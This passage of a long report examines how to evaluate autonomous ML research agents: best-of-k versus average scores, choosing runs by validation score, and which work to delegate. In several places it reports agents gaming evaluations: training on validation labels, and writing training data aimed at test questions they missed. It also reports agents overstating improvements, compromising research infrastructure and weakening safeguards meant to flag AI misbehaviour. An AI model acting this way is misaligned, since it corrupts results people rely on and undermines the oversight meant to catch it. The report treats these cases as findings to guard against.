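The researchers add that counting the seven benchmarks as zero improvement would lower Gemini's average without changing their conclusions, because other agents improved all seven. Zero is a fair value because the user would still have the published model. The size of the drop depends on which benchmarks are counted as zero, and the researchers name only TIDMAD, which took five runs. Counting Gemini's 14.0% gain on TIDMAD as zero lowers its average from 6.8% to 6.1%. If its gains on the other six were typical of the remaining benchmarks, counting all seven as zero would lower the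 average to about 4.2%, close to Codex's 4.4%. Gemini's apparent lead over Codex may therefore come largely from the extra attempts.

Under the *Accelerate Bench* rule, a missing model would count as the agent's failure, unlike a server outage. Repeating runs until one succeeds leaves the agent's failures out of the average, which would raise the erratic agent's mean from 0.39 to 0.56.

Researchers may still have good reason to repeat such runs, because a score from a later run shows what the agent can do once it follows the instructions. The published table should then list the number of runs started beside the number scored, and add a second average that gives first-run failures a stated value. It should also include the compute used by every attempt. If all of Gemini's runs lasted the full 12 hours on eight GPUs, they took 3,072 GPU-hours, compared with 1,920 for an agent that never needed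 a second run.

### Medals in any run and medals per run

MLE-bench's main score, the "Any-Medal" rate, is the share of competitions in which a run earns a medal, averaged over runs. It is easy to misread as the share in which at least one of several runs earned a medal. *ScienceFlow* uses the label in both senses. Its main results give an Any-Medal rate of 70.2%, the average of three runs that won 54, 53 and 51 medals. In its results for individual competitions, a tick under "Any-Medal" means that at least one of the three runs won a medal, and 54 competitions (72.0%) have a tick.

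The ScienceFlow team uses the 70.2% figure in comparisons with other systems. It reports the 72.0% separately as a descriptive figure that records the best outcome across runs. That is the right choice, because the 72.0% is a pass@3 score, which depends on the number of attempts.

The two figures together also show how consistent the system was. One run won 54 medals on its own, so it won a medal in every competition where any run did. The other two runs, with 53 and 51 medals, must have won theirs among those 54 competitions. ScienceFlow therefore won medals in all three runs in 50 or 51 competitions, in some but not all runs in three or four competitions, and in no runs in the other 21. Its pass^3 is 66.7% or 68.0%, close to its average.

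Confusing the two measures would matter little for a system this steady, but much more for an erratic one. Treating o1-preview's 34.1% with eight attempts as its medal rate for a single attempt would make it look twice as successful as it is.

The team's overview of performance under tighter limits mixes two measures. In 35 of the 75 competitions (46.7%), at least one of three runs had a medal-winning result within four hours, but the 24-hour figure shown beside this one is a three-run average. Using a best-of-three figure for four hours tends to make the shorter limit look less harmful than it would be for a typical run. The team warns in an appendix that the four-hour figure is not an average of separate four-hour runs. Such warnings would be less necessary if the label included the number of runs, as in "medal in at least one of three runs".

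### Comparing systems that followed different rules

A system with more attempts has an advantage in a best-of-k comparison. If two identical agents had eight runs and three runs, their best scores would differ by almost 0.6 standard deviations on average, according to the bell-curve approximation. If researchers publish every score, readers can remove this advantage by applying the group-counting formula with the same k to both systems.

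Other differences are harder to correct. Xin, Siow and colleagues (2026), in *EurekAgent*, ran their system once on each of seven MLE-bench competitions. It won medals in six (85.7%), while the best rivals on the public leaderboard had 71.4%, equivalent to five. Where a rival had several runs, the researchers used the upper end of its reported range. Several differences affect this comparison:

| Difference | Which side it favours |
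|---|---|
| One EurekAgent run against the upper end of rivals' ranges | The rivals |
| Web search and a browser for EurekAgent | EurekAgent, over any rival without them |
| Scores from a hidden evaluator during EurekAgent's run | EurekAgent, strongly, if the evaluator used the test data |
| Competitions chosen by how often earlier agents had won medals in them | Unclear |

Using the upper end is cautious because it raises the rivals' scores and leaves the researchers' own unchanged. A single run that wasn't picked from several is equally likely to be lucky or unlucky, so it adds noise rather than bias.

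Web access could matter a great deal because the competitions are old and many of their solutions are public. EurekAgent's planning sessions may search for existing open-source solutions, whereas ScienceFlow allowed its agent to download only software packages and publicly available models.

The evaluator may matter even more. In EurekAgent, up to three sessions work in parallel in each of up to 12 rounds. They submit candidate solutions to a hidden evaluator, receive official scores and continue from the best solutions. This is sound if the scores come from validation data, but if they come from the competition's test data, the final result is the best of many submissions, selected using the test set, even though the researchers count it as one run. Xin and colleagues do not specify which data the evaluator uses for MLE-bench.

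Choosing competitions by earlier agents' medal rates has a less obvious effect on the comparison, and its overall direction is uncertain. The seven include two in which earlier agents won medals only 0.4% of the time, which holds down the rivals' scores but gives a new system a chance to stand out. The two easiest competitions have the opposite effect. Naming the seven competitions and their medal rates, as Xin and colleagues do, lets readers repeat the comparison on other sets.

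EurekAgent also leads by only one competition. By itself, a result of six medals in seven attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 42% to more than 99%, so it does not establish that EurekAgent is better than its rivals.

Computing power can have a similar effect. ScienceFlow could use up to two GPUs for each competition, while MLE-bench's standard setup has one. Its developers estimate that with one GPU, ScienceFlow's medal rate would have been 63.6% instead of 70.2%. That is below the 65.3% of MLEvolve, the strongest earlier system in their comparison. They say that hardware varied between systems, and they compare the systems by elapsed time. The second GPU may account for all of ScienceFlow's lead over any rival that used only one.

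### Expecting a recorded success to happen again

An agent that solves a task in one run may fail it in another, although readers who see the success on a leaderboard or in a demonstration naturally expect the agent to repeat it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) reports 24 tasks with at least one pass in five repeated runs, but only 12 with a pass in all five. Reporting only the best result for each task would list all 24 as solved and hide the failed runs on half of them.

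Those 12 inconsistent tasks had one to four passes each, so together they account for 12 to 48 passing runs. The 12 consistent tasks account for another 60. Between 17% and 44% of all passes therefore came from inconsistent tasks, and readers can't tell from a single recorded pass whether the task was one of them.

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A result selected because it is high is usually partly due to good luck, which does not carry over to the next run. A made-up example shows the size of the effect. An agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of 50 tasks and 20% of the time on each of another 50.

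| Result of the first run | Tasks expected | Expected to pass a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 55 | 42.5 (77%) |
| Fail | 45 | 12.5 (28%) |
| All tasks | 100 | 55 (55%) |

The agent doesn't change between runs, and its overall success rate stays at 55%. But a researcher who repeats only the passes sees the success rate fall from 100% to 77%, while one who repeats only the failures sees it rise from zero to 28%. Someone who sees that rise might credit it to a new prompt or a bug fix. To avoid this mistake, a study has to rerun the old version on the same failed tasks.

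A best result overstates typical performance more when it depended more on luck. Claude Opus 4.6's largest gain in the AGENT4SCI study, 64.4% on PFDelta, came from a run in which it happened to find the key change, and its three further runs averaged 42.4%. Its second-largest gain, 46.4% on Mars-Bench, depended little on luck, and its further runs averaged 45.7%.

In the constructed example, the erratic agent's best recorded score is 0.95, but its expected score on the next run is 0.39. The steady agent's best score is 0.69, and its expected score is 0.66. Researchers who want to claim that a result is repeatable should therefore run the winning configuration again and report only the new runs, because they chose that configuration for its original score.

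### When the best result is the right thing to report

Some questions are about whether an agent can reach a result at all. If one run in four improves a model by 65%, the other three runs do not make the improved model less useful. People can also reuse what the agent discovered, even if the agent cannot repeat the discovery reliably. Once a run has shown that including the power-balance error in the training objective helps, engineers can include it every time.

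Zhong and colleagues say that what matters most in AGENT4SCI is whether the best run brings a new insight to the scientific problem, and they advise against using the benchmark to rank agents. That purpose justifies reporting the best run, but not ranking agents by the averages of single runs.

Xin and colleagues give a good example of how to check a best result. EurekAgent wrote several programs to run a matrix calculation as fast as possible on a graphics processor. The researchers then timed the finished programs again alongside the leading entries from a public contest, using the same processor and correctness tests for all of them, and ten measured rounds in random order. EurekAgent's best program had a median time of 2,005 microseconds, 4.3% faster than the best contest entry. The number of unsuccessful versions that came first does not matter, because the speed is a property of the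 finished program.

It does matter for predicting what another run would achieve. Xin and colleagues also report that their four best programs were all faster than the contest entries, and see this as a sign of stable performance rather than one lucky candidate. But all four came from the same run, where later work could build on earlier discoveries, so they provide little evidence about how a second run would perform.

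Readers can take a best-of-k figure as sound evidence that a result is reachable if they also know k, the selection rule and the total cost. Without k, they cannot tell whether to expect such a result after three attempts or three hundred. They need the selection rule to judge whether they could have identified the best run themselves. If the researchers picked that run by its held-out score, the figure is an upper limit on what a user would get from the same runs.

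The number of attempts can be larger than the stated k. Zhong and colleagues studied agents' failures on 20 benchmarks, wrote extra instructions for the agents, and then tested those instructions on the same 20 benchmarks. The instructions contain no hints about particular benchmarks, but the researchers acknowledge that the gains may not fully transfer to other tasks. Runs used to develop a prompt or a harness are part of the search, so a report should mention them even if the final comparison excludes them.

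Costs need to be reported with the same care. For each competition, ScienceFlow reports what a run spent on the language model up to its first medal-winning result, or over the whole run if it never won a medal. This figure shows how early success came, but neither the agent nor a user would know to stop there, because the agent does not see the test scores. Anyone repeating the result would have to pay the full cost of all three runs, including the graphics processors.

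### A model results table

The table below gives the full constructed example, with made-up scores and costs. The table also adds an eleventh run by the erratic agent, cut short by a server outage, to show how an exclusion should be reported.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 10 | 11 |
| Runs excluded | 0 | 1 (server outage; replaced under a rule fixed in advance) |
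| Runs counted | 10 | 10 |
| Runs finished with a usable result | 10 | 7 |
| Score for a run without a usable result | 0 | 0 |
| Every counted score | 0.62, 0.64, 0.65, 0.65, 0.66, 0.66, 0.67, 0.68, 0.68, 0.69 | 0, 0, 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.375 |
| Worst score | 0.62 | 0 |
| Expected best of 3 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Best of all 10 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
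| Selection rule for both best scores | Highest held-out score, which a user could not see | Highest held-out score, which a user could not see |
| Total cost, including failed and excluded runs | $80 | $77 |

The row with every score is the most useful, because readers can calculate any other measure from it, including a best-of-k for a different k. Showing the failures also lets readers compare the cost per usable result, which was $11 for the erratic agent and $8 for the steady one, even though the erratic agent's total cost was slightly lower.

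A benchmark with dozens of tasks would need one such table per task, which is too much for the body of a paper but easy to publish as a data file. The paper can then give the averages over tasks and the number of tasks the agent solved in every run, in only some runs, and in none.

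## Running several attempts and keeping the best one

Keeping the best of k runs becomes a usable way of working when someone can pick the best run without seeing its held-out score. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before the first run, fix the number of attempts, the rules they must obey and the score that will decide between them.
2. Run k independent attempts with the same configuration.
3. Reject every attempt that breaks a rule or leaves no working model.
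4. Score the remaining models on the same validation data and keep the best.
5. Score the winner once on fresh data that played no part in any earlier decision.

The fifth step gives an unbiased estimate only the first time. A user who dislikes the result and tests the runner-up on the same data is now using that data to choose between attempts, and needs another data set for the final estimate.

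The score used to choose the best attempt should measure what the user needs from the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two finished models from their flight-delay study, with AUCs of 0.7695 and 0.7471. They calculated how many positive cases each would catch for a team that sees a million cases a month, of which 1% are positive. The team would catch more with the higher-AUC model if it could review 20,000 cases (1,351 against 1,287), but fewer if it could review only 5,000 (562 against 603). A team with the smaller capacity should therefore choose the model that catches the most positives in the 5,000 cases it ranks highest.

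### Choosing a model is easier than ranking agents

The flight-delay study is the most thorough test of the whole procedure. Its 584 runs came in three sets. The first set had 116 runs of six harnesses with several models, mostly three per combination. The second had 312 runs of three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models, 52 per combination. The third had 156 runs of the same three harnesses with GLM-5.3, a larger version of one of those two models.

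Three runs were too few to rank the harnesses. In the first set, on four of the six models, the best and worst harness averages were about as far apart as the best and worst runs of a single harness. In the second set, among runs that obeyed the rules, the typical run-to-run standard deviation was 0.0107 AUC, while the averages of the six configurations spanned only 0.0095. For pairs of configurations with the same model, the researchers compared every possible group of three runs from one with every such group from the other. The weaker configuration had the higher average in 28% to 44% of the comparisons, depending on the pair, where 50% would be no better than chance.

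The same few runs were enough to find a better model, however. Here the researchers drew k attempts from one configuration, rejected any that broke the rules or could not run, and kept the one with the best validation score:

| Attempts | Median held-out AUC of the kept model | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Gain in the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | 0.7220 | 0.7587 | – |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.7355 | 0.7641 | 0.0081 |
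| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.7409 | 0.7645 | 0.0114 |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.7460 | 0.7663 | 0.0136 |

Three attempts gave more than half the benefit of ten. Most of the benefit came from avoiding poor results. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076. Three attempts produced at least one acceptable model more than 99.8% of the time.

Choosing among trained models is easier than ranking agents because the user only needs to know how good each model is, and 100,000 validation flights are enough to measure its AUC to within about 0.0015. Ranking two agents requires estimating how well they would do in other runs. The difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.0087, which is larger than the widest gap between harnesses on the same language model, 0.0053. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a gap that small takes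 dozens of runs of each agent.

Extra attempts can also be cheaper than a better model. One run with GLM-5.3 cost about $9.50 at list prices and gave a median AUC of 0.7482. Three runs with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash cost about $1.90 in total, and the best of the three had a median AUC of 0.7473. These prices exclude the models' hidden reasoning and the work of checking each attempt, so the real saving is uncertain, but those costs would have to be large to cancel a fivefold difference. The best of three GLM-5.3 runs had a higher median AUC of 0.7564.

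Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka defined the selection procedure after scoring the runs, so this is a re-analysis rather than a planned test. That is less of a concern than it would be with a complicated procedure, because this one has few settings they could have adjusted to suit the results.

### Checking the rules before comparing scores

Ten runs in the second set broke the task's data rules, and they included the set's seven highest scores. Five trained on the labelled validation flights and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five calculated features from the batch of flights they were predicting, so the prediction for one flight depended on which others were in the batch. They scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The best run that obeyed the rules scored 0.7695.

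None of these runs had access to the held-out flights, and the high scores may reflect a real gain from extra, more recent data. But once a model has trained on the validation flights, its validation score no longer measures how well it predicts new ones and can't be compared fairly with the scores of other runs. A user who picks the highest score without first checking the run will tend to choose one of these.

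Running more attempts makes it more likely that the highest-scoring one broke a rule. About 2.2% of runs both broke a rule and outscored every compliant run. If each attempt has that chance, about 7% of groups of three attempts and 20% of groups of ten would include at least one such run. The rate varied by configuration, from none of 52 runs to five of 52.

The researchers checked every delivered program for violations by tracing whether validation labels reached the training step and whether any statistic came from the flights being scored. They then had to read each flagged case, and seven across the study were acceptable. A simpler test, which flags any run whose best validation score exceeds its held-out score by more than 0.03, would have rejected two compliant runs and missed two that trained on the validation labels.

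Preventing violations is safer than tracing them afterwards, because tracing finds only the kinds of violation that someone thought to look for. If the agent can get a validation score from a separate program but never sees the labels, it cannot train on them. To check for features taken from the batch, a tester can score the same flight in different batches and see whether its prediction changes.

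### Why the winner's score is too high

Even when every run stays within the rules, the winning validation score is an overestimate because of regression to the mean. The size of the error depends on how much of the variation between scores is noise.

Suppose the true quality of ten runs varies with a standard deviation of 0.01, and measurement noise adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²), or 0.0141. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be 0.022 better than the average run. Only half of the variance in the scores comes from real differences, so on average only half of that lead, or 0.011, is real.

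The noise also led the user to pick a run that is 0.0045 worse than the truly best one, which is 0.0154 above average. A fresh score corrects the overestimate but cannot recover that loss.

The same reasoning gives a general formula, as long as scores roughly follow a bell curve:

real gain from keeping the best of k = m × ρ × s

Here m is the same multiplier (0.85 for three runs), s is the standard deviation of the runs' true quality, and ρ is the correlation between true quality and the score used to choose a run. The correlation is 1 with oracle selection and 0.71 in the example.

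Noise shrinks as the validation set grows, so its size largely determines ρ. The flight-delay study puts the standard error of an AUC on a million flights at 0.00049. Scaling that error to smaller validation sets, and keeping the observed spread of 0.0107 between runs, gives these estimates for the best of ten:

| Validation flights | Noise in each score | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Real lead | Share of the oracle's gain |
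|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.0155 | 0.029 | 0.009 | 57% |

With 1,000 validation flights instead of 100,000, the winner would look better but actually be worse. The estimates are somewhat pessimistic because they treat the noise in each run's score as independent. All runs are scored on the same flights, so some of the noise affects every run equally and cancels out when the user compares them.

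The actual results fit the first row. Within a configuration, validation and held-out scores ranked the runs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Oracle selection would have raised the average held-out score of the kept model by at most 0.00005 AUC.

Each run also uses the validation data to make its own choices, up to 40 times in the flight task, before anyone compares runs. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) defines the resulting error as the gap between the chosen model's true error and its validation error after T rounds of feedback. This gap can grow with T, but the paper notes that machine-learning benchmarks often stay informative after heavy reuse. In the flight task, for example, 40 rounds of feedback per run left the ranking of runs almost intact.

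### A later year kept a third of the gain

The validation flights and the held-out flights both came from 2006. A team that builds such a model wants to predict flights that haven't happened yet, so Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the delivered programs and scored them on a million flights from 2007:

| | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting script, compliant runs | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
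| Compliant runs worse than the starting script | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Typical run-to-run standard deviation | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Gain from keeping the best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |

Only a third of the agents' improvement and about a quarter of the benefit of making three attempts remained in the 2007 scores. Within a configuration, runs' 2006 and 2007 scores had a rank correlation of just 0.38, so the formula gives a benefit from three attempts of 0.85 × 0.38 × 0.0060 = 0.0019, close to the measured 0.0022. The benefit shrank because the best run for 2006 was often not the best for 2007, and because runs differed less in their 2007 scores.

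More 2006 data would not have helped, either for validation or as a second held-out set. Where data change over time, the fresh data in the fifth step should come from a later period than the validation data. The study did not test why the gains shrank, but the agents may have fitted patterns specific to 2006, such as delays at particular airports.

### Losing medals by choosing the wrong submission

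Selection has been much less reliable on MLE-bench. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that search through many candidate solutions to each competition. The best design raised the medal rate on a mostly low-complexity subset from 39.6% to 47.7%. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites another finding from that work, that submitting the candidate with the best test score instead of the best validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Choosing the wrong candidate therefore lost at least as many medals as the better search had gained.

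These candidates came from within a run, while the flight study chose between finished runs, but the statistical problem is the same. Differences between the tasks explain why the loss was so much larger on MLE-bench. The flight task supplies 100,000 labelled validation flights and one scoring script for every run. On MLE-bench, the agent may set aside only a small validation set and write its own scoring code. Two candidates' scores can then come from different data, and a bug can give a useless model a perfect score. Medals also have a sharp cut-off, so a slightly worse choice can lose a medal. Oracle selection also improves results more when there are more candidates to choose from.

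Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to remove the faults in scoring. They fixed one split of each competition's labelled data, with 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final submission. A separate program calculated every score, and the agents never saw the labels in the last two parts. They ran the system with and without this protocol on 30 competitions, three times each, and measured the percentile rank, roughly the share of human entries that a submission beats:

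| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed, hidden scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| With agents scoring themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The protocol made a large difference even though it took 20% of the labelled data away from training. Without it, two more days of work brought no improvement. The gain came partly from guiding the search better and partly from choosing a better submission at the end. After 24 hours, the chosen submissions were still about 4 percentile points behind the oracle's choices.

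The experiment also tested whether reusing the same validation data had made the agents overfit. It compared choosing the final submission by its score on the data that guided the search with choosing it by its score on the untouched 10%. Overfitting should have made the first method much worse, but the difference was marginal, and test performance kept improving with both. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent, noisy scoring caused the decline that earlier work had attributed to overfitting. Reuse also did little harm in the flight task, although both results could change with much longer searches.

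### Selection with newer models

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured the loss again with newer models. They first repaired four competitions that had leaked answers or missing data, then ran several systems on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU each. One system, Malena, is a single long session of a coding agent with a few extra tools. The others add more complex machinery for searching or managing the work.

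| System and model | Medal rate, chosen by validation score | Medal rate, chosen by oracle | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena, GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 65.0% | 2.5 |
| Malena, Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 65.6% | 5.6 |
| Arbor, GLM 5.2 | 45.8% | 47.5% | 1.7 |
| Arbor, Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 61.1% | 1.1 |
| AiScientist, GLM 5.2 | 47.1% | 49.9% | 2.8 |
| MLEvolve, GLM 5.2 | 39.2% | 50.0% | 10.8 |
| MLEvolve, Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 13.3 |
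| ScienceFlow, GLM 5.2 | 24.4% | 40.0% | 15.6 |

Newer models have not removed the problem, and the size of the loss depends heavily on the system. With Kimi K3, MLEvolve found medal-winning submissions in slightly more runs than Arbor did, but submitted them much less often. A comparison by oracle would put MLEvolve ahead, while a user would be better off with Arbor. (ScienceFlow's figure here is not comparable with its team's own 70.2%, which covers all 75 competitions and allowed a second processor.)

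How each system picks its submission may explain part of the pattern. MLEvolve automatically submits the candidate with the best validation score. A language model reads that score from the output of the candidate's own program. In AiScientist, the agent reviews the candidates against its experiment log before submitting. In one case it compared a blend of two models with each model alone, using the same cross-validation procedure for all three. Brilliantov and colleagues did not swap the selection rules between systems, so they cannot say how much of the difference the rules cause.

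Their comparison of ways to spend 24 hours bears more directly on running several attempts. In one version, independent sessions of up to six hours filled the day, and the submission with the best reported validation score won. In the others, each new session built on earlier work, or one session ran throughout. All used GLM 5.2 on 29 competitions:

| How the agent spent 24 hours | Percentile, chosen by validation score | Percentile, chosen by oracle | Gap |
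|---|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Sessions that each improve the previous result | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Sessions that each improve the best result so far | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Independent sessions | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

The independent sessions produced a submission as good as the continuous session's best, but selecting by validation score often missed it. Nearly all of the five-point difference between the two methods therefore comes from choosing the wrong submission. The continuous session also won medals 11.9 percentage points more often (95% interval 5.6 to 18.6).

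Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that the scores of independent sessions are hard to compare because each session designs its own validation split. A session with an easy split reports a high score even if its model is poor. A continuous session keeps the same split, so its scores are at least on a common scale. The greater variation among independent attempts may also contribute, because an oracle that always picks the best attempt gains more when attempts vary more.

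They also tried three remedies on independent sessions, with 12 hours in total:

| Remedy | Percentile, chosen by validation score | Percentile, chosen by oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict instructions about validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| A hidden validation set shared by all sessions | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| A shared simple solution as the starting point | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

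The shared starting point cut the selection gap by more than half, but only by making the best submissions worse. The submission the user received did not improve, so a small gap is a poor goal in itself. The score of that submission is a better measure. The hidden validation set left less data for training, which may have offset any benefit from better choices. The intervals overlap so much that none of the remedies is clearly better than doing nothing.

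Surprisingly, a shared hidden set helped little here but a lot in *AIRA2*. There, the hidden scores guided the entire search as well as the final choice, and each competition had eight processors instead of one, so poor scores could misdirect more searching. The two studies also used different models and harnesses, and neither isolates the reason for the difference.

### Independent attempts or one longer effort

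If the validation scores are reliable, more attempts never hurt on average, but they may not be the best use of computing power. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this with eight processors and their fixed, hidden scoring. In one version, agents kept producing new solutions from scratch and the system kept the best. In the other, agents could start from and combine the best solutions so far in a shared pool. After 24 hours, the independent attempts reached the 64.0th percentile and the shared version reached the 71.8th. After 72 hours, the shared version had reached 76.0, while the independent attempts had improved only to 65.2, barely ahead of the 63.5 that a single processor reached by building on earlier solutions.

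Brilliantov and colleagues also tested three continuous sessions running in parallel on one machine, using 14 of the harder competitions. Compared with one session, the oracle's percentile rose from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen submission's percentile rose only from 66.5 to 67.8, and its medal rate fell from 55.7% to 52.4%. Neither change in the chosen submission's results is distinguishable from chance. The three sessions shared one processor, which put them at a slight disadvantage, though a user with a fixed budget would face the same constraint.

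These results are compatible with the flight-delay study, where runs were short and cheap, scores were directly comparable, and the main risk was an unlucky run. When a task rewards long refinement and the agent has to create its own validation in each attempt, one longer run can work better. A user can also combine the two approaches by making two or three full-length attempts with the same validation split and scoring script.

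Longer runs need a selection rule too, because the last version is often not the best. In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents collected training data for small language models over five rounds. After each round they saw the models' scores on one set of tests, but the final scores came from a different, unseen set. In seven of nine configurations, the last round did not have the best score on the visible tests. For Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, the model from the last round scored 1.0 point above the starting model on the unseen tests, averaged over three starting models and five subjects. Picking the round with the best visible scores raised this gain to 2.3 points. Using the unseen tests to pick the best round for each subject would give 4.1 points, but that figure combines scores from different models, so it does not describe a model anyone could deploy.

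### When the attempts have no score to choose by

All of these methods need a validation score. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) studied AutoExperiment, a task where the agent doesn't have one. The agent gets a research paper and its code, with at least one important function removed from the code and the results deleted from the paper. It has to rewrite the function, run the experiment and report the numbers. It passes if every number is within 5% of what the original code produces. The agent can see whether its program runs, but not whether the numbers are right.

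The researchers tested 85 functions from four papers, removing one at a time. GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with one attempt and 48.2% with at least one success in five attempts (pass@5). Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 31.8% and 42.2%. The researchers also asked each model to pick the best of its own five attempts. This beat a single attempt but fell well short of pass@5, which assumes a judge that always recognises a correct answer. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may judge better.

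## Deciding what work to give an autonomous research agent

An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten can be very useful for one job and a liability in another. Before handing over a piece of research, a user can ask four questions, in this order:

1. Can someone check the result cheaply and correctly?
2. What would a bad result cost?
3. Will later steps build on the result?
4. Who will review the failures?

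Checking comes first because it changes the answers to the other three. A user who can recognise a bad result and throw it away loses little more than the price of the attempt, and no later step builds on the mistake. The answers also determine which measure of the agent's performance matters most:

| Situation | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap, correct check exists | pass@k, together with the cost of k attempts | Making a program faster when tests can confirm its output |
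| A person reviews every result | pass@1, because bad results take up reviewing time too | Drafting an analysis for a colleague to read |
| Neither | pass^k, or the score of the worst run | Retraining a model every night and putting it straight into use |

### When one success is enough

The clearest example of a sound check comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. A computer program can check the proof step by step, so one success is enough, however many agents fail. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but that takes far less work than checking the whole proof by hand.

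On October 6, OpenAI released more mathematical results, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A proof checker rejects errors like this, which a human reader can easily miss.

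Most machine-learning results are harder to check than a formal proof but easier than an essay. A held-out score is easy to compute, but it is a valid check only if the agent had no improper way to raise it. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 91 runs from PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to train a small language model to do well on one of six tests. Their method flagged 10 of 14 runs on a function-calling test for breaking the evaluation rules, and none of 15 on a competition mathematics test. PostTrainBench's own auditors found cheating in eight of the 14 and none of the 15. The most common trick was to see which test questions the model got wrong and write training examples that covered them.

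A check that works on one task can therefore fail on another, even with the same agents. The user has to test the check, for example by reading the logs of the highest-scoring runs. In the flight-delay study, the seven highest scores in the largest set all came from runs that broke the data rules.

### What a bad result costs

A bad result may only waste an attempt, or it may do lasting damage. A failed run on the flight-delay task wastes little more than the run itself. A false research finding can do more harm, because other people may spend weeks on it before anyone notices the error.

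An agent with access to real systems can also do harm while it works. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In October, the company reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

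Checking the final result does not prevent harm of this kind, and making more attempts increases the risk. If each run has a 1% chance of doing damage, the chance that at least one of k runs does so is 1 − 0.99^k, or about 10% for ten runs and 63% for a hundred. The user therefore has to restrict what the agent can access before relying on repeated attempts.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a project has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and one mistake spoils the project. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten steps succeed is:

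0.9^10 = 0.35

Now suppose someone checks each step and lets the agent retry once if it fails. A step then goes wrong only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. The chance for the whole project becomes:

0.99^10 = 0.90

Without any checks, the agent would need to be right 99% of the time at each step to do as well.

The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and that the retry has the same 90% chance as the first attempt. Real checks miss some failures. Retries also tend to do worse than first attempts, because a step that has failed once is more likely to be a hard one. Relaxing either assumption removes much of the benefit:

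| Arrangement | Success at each step | Success in all ten |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 90% | 35% |
| Check catches half of failures; retry works 90% of the time | 94.5% | 57% |
| Check catches all failures; retry works half the time | 95% | 60% |
| Check catches all failures; retry works 90% of the time | 99% | 90% |

### Building on improvements that were not real

In research, the agent usually decides for itself whether a step worked. Shi and colleagues compared these judgments with the recorded results on two tasks. In the nanoGPT speedrun, the agent tries to train a small language model faster than the standing record. In Chip-Bench, it improves a hardware design that a hidden program grades. They counted an improvement as real if it beat the best result so far in that run.

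| | Speedrun | Chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a recorded result | 310 | 150 |
| Real improvements, when the agent claimed one | 16% | 29% |
| Real improvements, when the agent saw none | 1% | 20% |
| Real improvements, when the agent gave no verdict | 3% | 31% |
| Claimed improvements that a later experiment built on | 91% | 52% |

On the speedrun, most of the agent's claims of improvement were wrong, but a claim was still some evidence of a real improvement. On chip design, an experiment was no more likely to be a real improvement when the agent claimed it was one than when the agent had not commented on it.

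The speedrun errors occur because results vary more between runs of the same configuration than they do with most changes to it, so an agent that tests each change once is mostly measuring noise. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 (60%) built on an improvement that was not real. A false improvement does less damage than a failed step in the ten-step example, because a change that does nothing may leave the model as good as before. But it wastes later experiments and puts a false claim in the final write-up. Repeating a promising experiment before building on it would catch many of these errors, but the agent would try fewer ideas.

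These figures come from only 10 chip-design runs and six speedrun runs, and another language model extracted the agents' verdicts from the logs. The exact percentages could be quite different for other agents and tasks.

### The cost of an accepted result

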